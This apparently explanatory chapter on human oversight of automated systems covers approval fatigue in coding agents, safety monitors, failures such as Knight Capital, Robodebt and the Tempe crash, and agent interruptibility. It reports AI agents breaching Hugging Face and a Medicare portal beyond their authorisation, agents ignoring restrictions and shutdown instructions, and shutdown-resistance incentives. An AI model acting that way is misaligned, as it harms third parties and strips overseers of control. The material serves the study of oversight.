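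The workers apparently corrected individual cases without finding out that the tool was faulty. It showed only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs as well might have exposed the fault. Showing them might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. Successful overrides can hide a fault, so a manager should count them and ask why they cluster.

### Approving the commands of a coding agent

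Programmers who use AI agents supervise them at a much faster pace. Anthropic's agent Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default. The figures on how people use these permissions come from Anthropic itself, which had a commercial interest in the results.

Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. The figure alone doesn't prove this, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejects nothing else would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before it starts work, which is stronger evidence. A plan comes once and concerns what the user wants, while permission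 requests may interrupt the user dozens of times a day.

In one experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

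The company also submitted the same commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. A tester working alongside the classifier would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A second check helps less when the same cases are difficult for both.

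The experiment probably exaggerates how careless programmers are, because the testers had no code of their own to lose. It also measured only missed dangers, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The announcement does not report how many harmless commands this classifier blocked in the experiment.

Data from real sessions suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is less reliable because users chose their own mode, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

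Many users had already given up the manual check, although it was still available. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, often broad enough to allow practically anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

An earlier analysis, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is more favourable to users. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The share of the agent's turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9%. The company concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring and step in when something goes wrong.

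That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that anyone noticed a danger. When Anthropic had its own model sort the reasons, the most common was that the user wanted to add technical context or a correction (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases, users had received enough help. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. The interrupt rate does show that somebody is watching at least some of the time, but people notice little when they answer one request after another, as the planted commands showed.

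The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps only when the agent detects that it is uncertain.

### Rules that require a human

Many laws and guidelines rely on a person to review a machine's decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend such reviews, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. He concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them.

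Green's second objection is that the rules do harm by creating what he calls a false sense of security. A government agency that could not justify letting an algorithm decide on welfare benefits may still use one if an official signs each decision. The signature makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors from the vendor and the agency's management to the official, who may have had a few minutes per case.

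He wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the justification was approved. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer.

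The Allegheny County hotline does not fit well with Green's general verdict that oversight fails. Users of the county's risk-assessment tool, one of two controversial tools to which Green devotes part of his survey, corrected many of its errors. This weakens his proposal less than his verdict, because the county's records are the sort of evidence he would demand.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) name four conditions a supervisor must meet for her oversight to reduce risk. She must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to relevant knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit her role.

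A working stop button helps to meet the condition of causal power, which also includes the authority to press the button. The hotline workers had slightly less causal power when they needed a supervisor's approval. They had good access to knowledge because they could check the score against the call and the records. A welfare official who sees only the score lacks this access, however conscientious she is. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the European Union's AI Act, likewise lists transparent models and clear feedback in the user interface among the conditions for people to take control.

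Self-control means acting on one's own judgement, which becomes harder when people are tired, distracted or in the habit of clicking "yes". The falling rejection rate among the coding testers is consistent with weakening self-control. It is also consistent with a failure of the fourth condition, because the testers had come to complete programming tasks and each rejection took time. An organisation that pays reviewers by the number of cases they close gives them the same reason to approve.

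The four conditions explain how Green can be right about many policies even though the hotline staff did well. They don't remove his objection, because an agency can meet all four without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. It could test this by planting known errors among the real cases, as in the coding experiment, and recording the errors reviewers miss and the correct outputs they reject.

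### When only a machine is fast enough

Some failures happen too fast for people to respond, however well trained they are. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary "whatever the investment needed". She wrote that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

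Stock exchanges halt trading automatically to give people time to respond. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except shortly before closing time. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. The rule depends only on the size of the fall and the time of day, so it works even if nobody understands why the market is falling. During the pause, traders can read the news, find faulty orders and switch off malfunctioning programs.

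The rule's simplicity also limits what it can detect. A 7% fall in the index triggers it whether the cause is a software error or a war, but a trading program that ruins its owner without moving the index does not.

An automatic halt can also change the behaviour it is supposed to control. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. The limits were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before they lost the chance. The authorities suspended the rule the same week.

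The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues devised the *Simplex architecture* for machines that can't simply stop. A complex controller does the job well but is too complicated to verify. A simple controller does it less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states. A monitor checks the current state and switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the system out of that set.

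Suppose a learned controller steers a warehouse robot towards a wall at speed v. The simple controller can only brake, with deceleration b, and needs the distance v²/(2b) to stop. The monitor checks the robot every Δ seconds. Between two checks, a bad command could make the robot accelerate at its maximum rate a. The robot may therefore continue under the learned controller only if its distance d from the wall satisfies

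d > vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot could cover before the next check, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it could have reached by then. At 2 m/s, with a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the limit is about 1.31 metres. Braking from 2 m/s takes 1 metre, but a monitor that waited until 1 metre remained could switch too late.

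Like the cap on the lender's payouts, the monitor doesn't need to predict the next command, because the inequality covers the worst command the motors can carry out. But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the floor is wet and b falls to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres to stop, and switching at 1.31 metres means it hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s. If the sensor doesn't detect a glass wall, the monitor never switches. The design also requires a simple controller that can reach safety, and someone who can define "safe" in terms of measurable quantities.

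No one has a mathematical inequality that identifies dangerous shell commands. Deleting a folder may be routine or disastrous depending on the project, so the Claude Code classifier has to judge context, without a proof that its judgement is correct. The UK company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples built to get past it. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the developers strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

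### What supervises the automatic controller?

Claude Code returns to manual approvals when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. People may do better at reviewing these requests than the testers did, because a request after several blocks is rare and serves as a warning. But a dangerous command that the classifier lets through doesn't count toward either limit, so it doesn't prompt a human review. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

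A second automatic monitor could watch the first, as Bainbridge suggested with her "alarms on alarms", but the second can fail too. It also adds little if it depends on the same sensor or misses the same cases. In the warehouse, a laser and a camera may both miss the glass wall, but a bumper switch would at least register contact with it.

Engineers usually end the series with a part that is simple enough to verify and that people test at intervals. Testing matters because a broken monitor can look the same as a working one that has detected no problem. If a monitor fails on average once in ten years and staff test it once a year, a fault remains undiscovered for about six months on average, so the robot runs without protection about 5% of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to about 0.4%. The tests show only whether the monitor still does what its designers intended. Someone who knows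 how the floor is used, including that the cleaners come at six, has to judge whether 1.31 metres is the right limit.

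## What happens when automated decisions run without effective supervision?

An automated decision is *unsupervised* if nobody who could change it examines it before it takes effect. An organisation can therefore employ supervisors and still make unsupervised decisions about people. Similarly, a warehouse robot whose safety monitor has failed runs without protection, even if the safety plan lists a manager responsible for it.

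Suppose a city uses cameras and software to fine drivers for illegal parking. The software issues 500 fines an hour, and one official has to sign each of them. A proper check of the photograph, number plate and parking signs takes her six minutes, so she can check only 10 fines an hour. She has to sign the other 490 without checking them, which leaves them unsupervised. The 10 she checks are also unsupervised if she has no authority to cancel a fine, or if the software posts the letters before she sees the list. Even if she has enough time and authority, automation bias may lead her to approve whatever the software proposes.

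Drivers can appeal, but an appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, and it corrects only the fines that someone contests.

### How wrong decisions add up

The number of wrong decisions depends on how fast the system decides, how often it is wrong and how long it keeps running:

wrong decisions = decisions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until someone notices and halts the system

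In the parking example, the software starts to confuse the letter O with the digit 0 at 8:00, so 4% of the fines go to the wrong people. The official notices at 14:00, and technicians switch the software off at 14:30. By then it has run for 6.5 hours:

500 × 0.04 × 6.5 = 130 wrong fines

Halving any of the three factors halves the number of wrong fines, so a city that can't make its software more accurate can protect just as many drivers by noticing faults sooner. Noticing the fault took six hours, and stopping the software took another half hour. An instant stop button would have prevented only 10 of the 130 wrong fines, while a complaints line that revealed the fault after one hour would have prevented 100. The official's own checks make little difference because she examines only 2% of the fines. Even if she catches every error among those, about 127 wrong fines remain.

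The formula assumes a constant speed and error rate, and it gives the same weight to a wrongful €30 fine as to a wrongly withdrawn driving licence. It also leaves out the work the city has to do after the halt to find the 130 wrongly fined drivers among 3,250 and pay them back.

Four questions help to explain why intervention came too late in five real cases: what people could see, what control points existed, who held them, and how long intervention took. The software in the Knight Capital and Robodebt cases followed fixed rules, so these two cases show the effect of missing control but are not evidence about machine learning.

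### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, used software to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old program. When orders reached that server on 1 August, the old program started and kept trading, because it no longer checked whether it had already filled an order. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

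From 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails about the error to a group of employees, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen raised no alarm, didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

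Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in total, so they grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the limit could have ended the trading almost at once, although such a low limit might also have interrupted normal business.

Without an automatic stop, halting the system depended on the technology staff, who had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They searched for the cause while the orders kept going out, although they could have disconnected the software without understanding the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old program there as well.

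Knight's trades also caused losses for other investors, who bought or sold at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other controls could stop erroneous orders.

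### Robodebt

Under the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran for years, the Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients reported every fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the system divided the annual income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match the recipient's reports. About 526,000 people received debt notices.

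A student who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half, has an annual income of A$26,000. The system averages this to A$1,000 a fortnight and treats her as having concealed that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although all her reports were correct. The tax data are also correct and the software applies its rule exactly, so ordinary fault monitoring would find nothing wrong.

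The people who received the notices and the tribunals that heard their appeals could see the error. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme stayed in place from 2015/2016 to 2019 despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Tribunals could cancel individual debts, but only the government could change the rule that produced them. The Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, called the system "extremely rigid" for this reason, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Successful appeals did not slow the notices, which totalled 526,000 over four years, or about 11,000 a month.

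In 2020, the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's prudential regulator. Refunds could not repair all the harm, and the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. But putting officials back would have helped only if they had been free to reject averaging. An official with orders to apply the rule would still have approved the student's debt. The Commission also found that the scheme did not comply with the legal rules for calculating income, so the harm is as much the fault of the officials and ministers who kept it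 running as of the lack of human review.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

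The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to the investigation quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The NTSB says she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes. Motivated people can keep watching an uneventful display for half an hour, so a natural decline in attention hardly explains the lapse.

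The operator had a working steering wheel and brake pedal. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software drove, and that Uber's own braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Herzberg's safety in an emergency therefore depended on the operator.

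A rough calculation suggests that an attentive driver who saw Herzberg when the software detected her could have stopped in time. The car was then about 109 metres away, travelling at about 70 km/h. If the driver had taken 2.7 seconds to react, the average in the takeover studies, about 56 metres would have remained, and full braking on a dry road needs about 27. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. By then, even with immediate full braking, the car would have hit her at about 26 km/h.

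An interior camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings, so nobody checked whether she was supervising the car.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how well its AI models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AI agents in these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, though no human had directed them to do so.

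OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent take part in unauthorised communication and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, and responders traced it to one of the tests. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service, and responders took it offline and revoked credentials. The response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' communication was, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

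The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, closed the vulnerability, replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt its servers, as it reported on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). To keep pace, its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They could defend their own systems but could not switch off the agents, because they didn't know whose they were. OpenAI could switch them off, but it noticed unusual activity on its own network only on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. Meanwhile, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal systems.

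OpenAI stopped the tests soon after investigating the alert. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, the company believed it had ended all work with the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. Ending one test required control over much less than shutting down every copy of a model. These dates show how quickly people acted, not whether an agent obeys a stop signal, which researchers test in experiments.

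The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI also has automatic monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the version of the monitors in use in August, which may have been better than the one available in July. Even an alert might not have prevented the breach, since the people who received the June alert let the test continue.

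OpenAI therefore now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles the ISO/IEC convention of treating uncertain states as unsafe. The rule would have stopped the June test only if OpenAI had rated that alert among the most severe.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the other case when it searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked its access to some information. The agent gained access to non-public files anyway. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient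 records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI controlled the agent and the Australian authorities controlled the portal, but neither noticed the access when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect it. OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*. It took another 30 days to inform the Australian authorities, which it did on 10 September by e-mail to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. The agency responsible for the portal passed the information to the national cyber security centre five days later, on 15 September.

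The exposure formula doesn't capture most of what went wrong here, because the delay did harm by preventing the cyber specialists from examining the agent's actions for 89 days, not by repeating a wrong decision thousands of times. The delay would have mattered far more if the portal had held patient records. TechRadar reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server, but nobody has made their contents public.

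OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests and had reported a later hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

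### Where the time went

| Case | First sign or event | Intervention or discovery | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | E-mails from 8:01 a.m. | Knight stops the orders at about 10:15 a.m. | About 2¼ hours |
| Robodebt | Tribunal decisions against averaging from 2017 | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November 2019 | More than 2 years |
| Tempe | The software detects the pedestrian | None in time | 5.6 seconds until impact |
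| Hugging Face | An OpenAI team observes unauthorised activity in late May | OpenAI stops the tests on 20 July | About 8 weeks |
| Medicare portal | The agent gains access on 18 June | OpenAI discovers this on 11 August | 54 days |

In each of these cases, most of the time passed before anyone decided to intervene, so a faster stop button would have made little difference. The delays had different causes. At Knight, the e-mails went to people who didn't read them. Australia's tribunals understood the error but had no power over the rule. The operator in Tempe had full control of the car but wasn't looking at the road. OpenAI's on-call staff received a warning and could have recommended a halt, but misjudged the danger.

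These five cases are known because they went badly. When a supervisor stops a faulty system in time, there is usually no public inquiry, so the cases can't show how often missing supervision leads to harm.

### When the law treats a decision as automated

European data-protection law also treats a decision differently depending on whether a person is involved in making it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan can have such effects, while recommending a film normally does not.

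The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

A decision can still count as "solely" automated under the GDPR when a human signs it, according to guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018. The human involvement has to be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The parking official with 7.2 seconds per fine would not qualify. An automatic limit on the size of fines is a controller in the sense of TS 8200, but it doesn't make the fines any less automated under the GDPR, because only human involvement counts.

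In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to an earlier step, the calculation of a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her only general information and argued that the lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

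The EU court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Otherwise, there would have been a gap in protection, because the bank could not have explained the score and the agency that could explain it would not have been subject to Article 22. Article 22 therefore applies to the agency even when a bank clerk makes the final decision, if the clerk almost always follows the score.

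The court did not set a percentage for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement between decisions and scores alone wouldn't show that a bank follows the scores blindly. To determine that, a court would have to look at what other evidence the clerks use and whether they depart from the score when that evidence contradicts it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court clarified what companies have to explain about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that claims the details are trade secrets has to submit them to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in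 secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Legislators have since moved towards allowing more automation. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 and permits many more solely automated decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data. It keeps the right to human intervention and defines solely automated decisions as those without "meaningful human involvement". In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

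Article 22 also covers only decisions about individuals, so in the EU it could have applied to a scheme like Robodebt but not to Knight's trades.

### What supervision costs

People make wrong decisions too, and checking takes time. In 2018, 36,560 people died on US roads, and the large majority of these deaths can be linked to human error, according to Senate testimony by the NTSB. The agency was presenting its findings on the Tempe crash, yet it still expected automated driving and collision-avoidance technology to save lives. The SEC likewise credits automated trading with faster execution and some lower costs.

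Faulty software can still make fewer errors than people. If parking officials got 10% of their fines wrong, the 3,250 fines from the example would contain 325 errors instead of the software's 130. But the software misreads the same plates every day, so one driver may be fined repeatedly until a technician corrects the fault for everyone. Officials make more varied mistakes, which a colleague is more likely to catch but no single correction can remove.

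Americans drove more than three trillion miles in 2018, or almost 90 million miles per road death. Uber's test fleet had covered only a few million miles by the time of the crash, and one death over that distance is too little evidence to tell whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The comparison also gives no reason to leave a car unsupervised while engineers are still finding its faults.

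Reviewing every decision can be expensive and slow. At six minutes per decision, a city would need 50 officials to review 500 decisions an hour. With only 10, the backlog would grow by 400 an hour. A delayed parking fine hurts nobody, but a delayed welfare payment may leave someone unable to pay the rent.

A welfare office could therefore pay clear approvals immediately and send only refusals and debt claims to officials. If refusals and debt claims make up a tenth of 500 decisions an hour, five officials are enough. The office would still have to check a random sample of the approvals, because people who receive too much may later have to pay it back.

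Robodebt did not deliver the savings that might have justified leaving people out of its decisions. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes the projected savings as unrealistic and lists the costs of running the scheme, trying to fix it, investigating it, settling the class action and cancelling the debts.

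## Can AI agents be stopped and redirected while they work?

A supervisor who notices a fault in time still needs a control that works. With an AI agent, the most readily available control is usually a typed instruction. Suppose a charity has an agent organise a conference and gives it access to the charity's e-mail and bank accounts. The agent has to invite 400 people and reserve a hall, and it delegates the catering to a second agent. After 150 invitations have gone out, the organiser sees that they give the wrong date and types "stop".

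### An instruction and an enforced control

The core of such an agent is a language model, which only produces text. Ordinary software around the model sends it the instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far. If the model's reply contains a request for an action, such as sending an e-mail, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no request or the software stops the process.

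The organiser's "stop" may enter this loop as just more text. The model will probably reply without requesting another e-mail, but that depends on its training, the rest of the record and partly on chance. The order also has to pass through the component whose mistake it should correct, as if a lawnmower's stop signal had to go through its route planner.

An enforced control acts outside the model. If the charity revokes the agent's access to the mail server, the server rejects invitation 151 no matter what the model writes.

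| Control | What has to work | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser types "stop" | The model has to respond as she intends | Everything, if it doesn't |
| The software refuses certain actions | The software has to recognise them | Actions that its rules don't cover |
| The charity revokes credentials | The mail server or bank has to check them | Work that needs no credentials, or uses others |
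| An administrator ends the process | The operating system has to respond | Other copies and delegated tasks |
| An administrator cuts the network connection | The agent must have no other connection | Local work, and jobs on other computers |

A typed "stop" can also be an enforced control if the software intercepts the word and ends the loop without calling the model. The organiser can't tell from the chat window whether her software does this. In TS 8200's terms, an intercepted stop meets the second condition of controllability whatever the model does, while an ordinary message meets it only if the model complies.

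### What continues after the stop

Ending the agent's process may not stop the catering agent, because the catering agent runs on another company's server with its own credentials. Even on a single Linux computer, ending a program does not automatically end the programs it started. Revoking an agent's credentials may not cut off its access immediately, because some services issue access tokens that remain valid until they expire.

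Stopping the agent does not recall the 150 invitations it has already sent. Someone has to send a correction, and if the charity has locked the whole e-mail account, it has to unlock the account first. An abrupt halt can also cause new errors. If the process ends after the agent has reserved the hall but before it has recorded the reservation, a restarted agent may make a second reservation. An atomic operation, in which either every step takes effect or none does, would prevent this, but a booking that involves the charity, the venue and a bank is hard to make atomic.

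It is therefore not obvious what "shut down" should mean. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent that is constructing a building when it receives the shutdown signal. If it immediately lets go of all its heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to dismantle what it has started, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days, so it isn't really shut down during that time.

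### A benchmark for control at runtime

Yige Li, Yunhao Feng and Jun Sun propose a definition for agents in *Position*, which appeared in May 2026. A controllable system remains "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" by explicit signals while it runs, and it keeps its ordinary usefulness when there are no such signals. They require five properties, which the conference agent can illustrate:

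- *Authority*: orders of higher priority prevail. The treasurer's spending limit overrides a caterer's e-mail asking for a larger deposit.
- *Interruptibility*: a stop takes effect in time and also closes detours, such as passing the remaining invitations to another agent.
- *Runtime enforceability*: the system can block an action during operation and doesn't rely on what the model learned in training.
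- *Persistence*: a ban on new payments still applies 200 steps later.
- *Auditability*: a log records the orders and their effects so that staff can examine them afterwards.

The definition is stricter than the one in TS 8200 because it requires reliability and continued usefulness, but it puts less emphasis on what the controller can see during operation. Li, Feng and Sun also sketch a control layer that every agent action would have to pass through. They describe it as a design target and did not build it.

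The ControlBench benchmark consists of 900 high-risk tasks, 150 in each of six categories. Each task combines an objective with a restriction, and the agent fails to yield if it materially advances the restricted behaviour. The test agent used OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents. It failed to yield in 63% of cases without added safeguards, 58% with a set of publicly available safety instructions, and 59% with a system that selects such instructions automatically. In tasks about gathering information on internal systems, the agent failed in 93% of cases, and the safeguards lowered this only to 90% and 91%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction in its text but continued towards the prohibited result.

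These percentages are a doubtful measure of whether an agent obeys a stop signal. Li, Feng and Sun generated the candidate tasks with adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to get a model to do something harmful. The agent received its task at the start and then worked through it. Another language model then read the full record and judged whether the agent's conduct was harmful. The verdict did not separately record whether a stop signal had arrived and whether the agent had obeyed it. The restriction in a task could also be implicit.

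The benchmark may therefore mix the ability to refuse harmful requests with the ability to stop when told. An agent that refuses every harmful request would get a perfect score even if it ignored every stop signal during harmless work, such as sending invitations with the wrong date. An agent that accepts a harmful task fails, although it might have stopped at once if given a stop signal. The 900 tasks also do not measure the second half of the definition. An agent that refused to do anything would never fail to yield, but nobody could use it.

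The appendix also gives reasons to doubt the comparison between the safeguards. Sessions without safeguards could last 15 minutes, with up to eight retries, while sessions with safeguards could last only ten minutes, with up to five. Some of the improvement may come from the shorter time, and at five percentage points it is only slightly more than chance could produce between two independent samples of 900 tasks.

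On the other hand, the automatic safeguard's 59% is more striking because the safeguard could learn from earlier parts of the same test. It worked through the tasks in batches of eight and derived new rules from sessions that the judge had rated as harmful or nearly harmful. But the system only added these rules as text to a file that the agent read at the start of a session. Neither safeguard included a stop that the agent could not bypass.

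ControlBench is fairly good evidence that one particular agent does not reliably follow written restrictions under adversarial pressure. It doesn't show how often agents ignore a plain "stop", or how well revoking credentials would have worked.

### Stop signals and changes of plan

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tests whether agents respond to a halt signal during a task. The signal comes from the server the agent is using. For example, a venue's booking site might answer a request with a notice to stop. Nothing forces the agent to comply. The OpenAI models in the test rarely detected the signal, while Google's Gemini detected it and stopped.

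A more prominent message may help if a model overlooks the signal to stop, but if the model notices the signal and carries on, the venue has to block its account. Because vendors' models differ, a charity should also repeat its stop tests whenever it changes the model behind its agent. In other experiments, too, some models have continued a task despite an instruction to shut down.

Often the organiser wants the agent to continue with the right date rather than stop. *Redirecting* an agent is harder than stopping it, because the agent has to work out which finished steps are still valid, which it must correct and what remains to be done. If the conference moves by a week, the guest list stays the same, but the hall may no longer be free.

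*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested whether users could redirect six language models while the models carried out tasks on websites. During a task, the user added, revised or withdrew a requirement. The study compared these runs with uninterrupted runs of the same tasks. Even capable agents often continued on assumptions that the user had just changed, or gave answers that did not fit the new goal. Further messages from the user generally helped, but the gains were uneven.

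These failures look like lapses of competence, since nobody was trying to trick the agents into harmful behaviour. They still matter for control, because an organiser who has corrected the date will assume that the agent is using the new one and may stop watching it. For a high-stakes task, it would be safer to halt the agent, have it list what it has already done, and restart it with a complete new instruction.

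### The off-switch game

An agent that understands a stop order perfectly may still have the reason Yampolskiy described to resist it, since it can't fill the conference hall once somebody has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would instead have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

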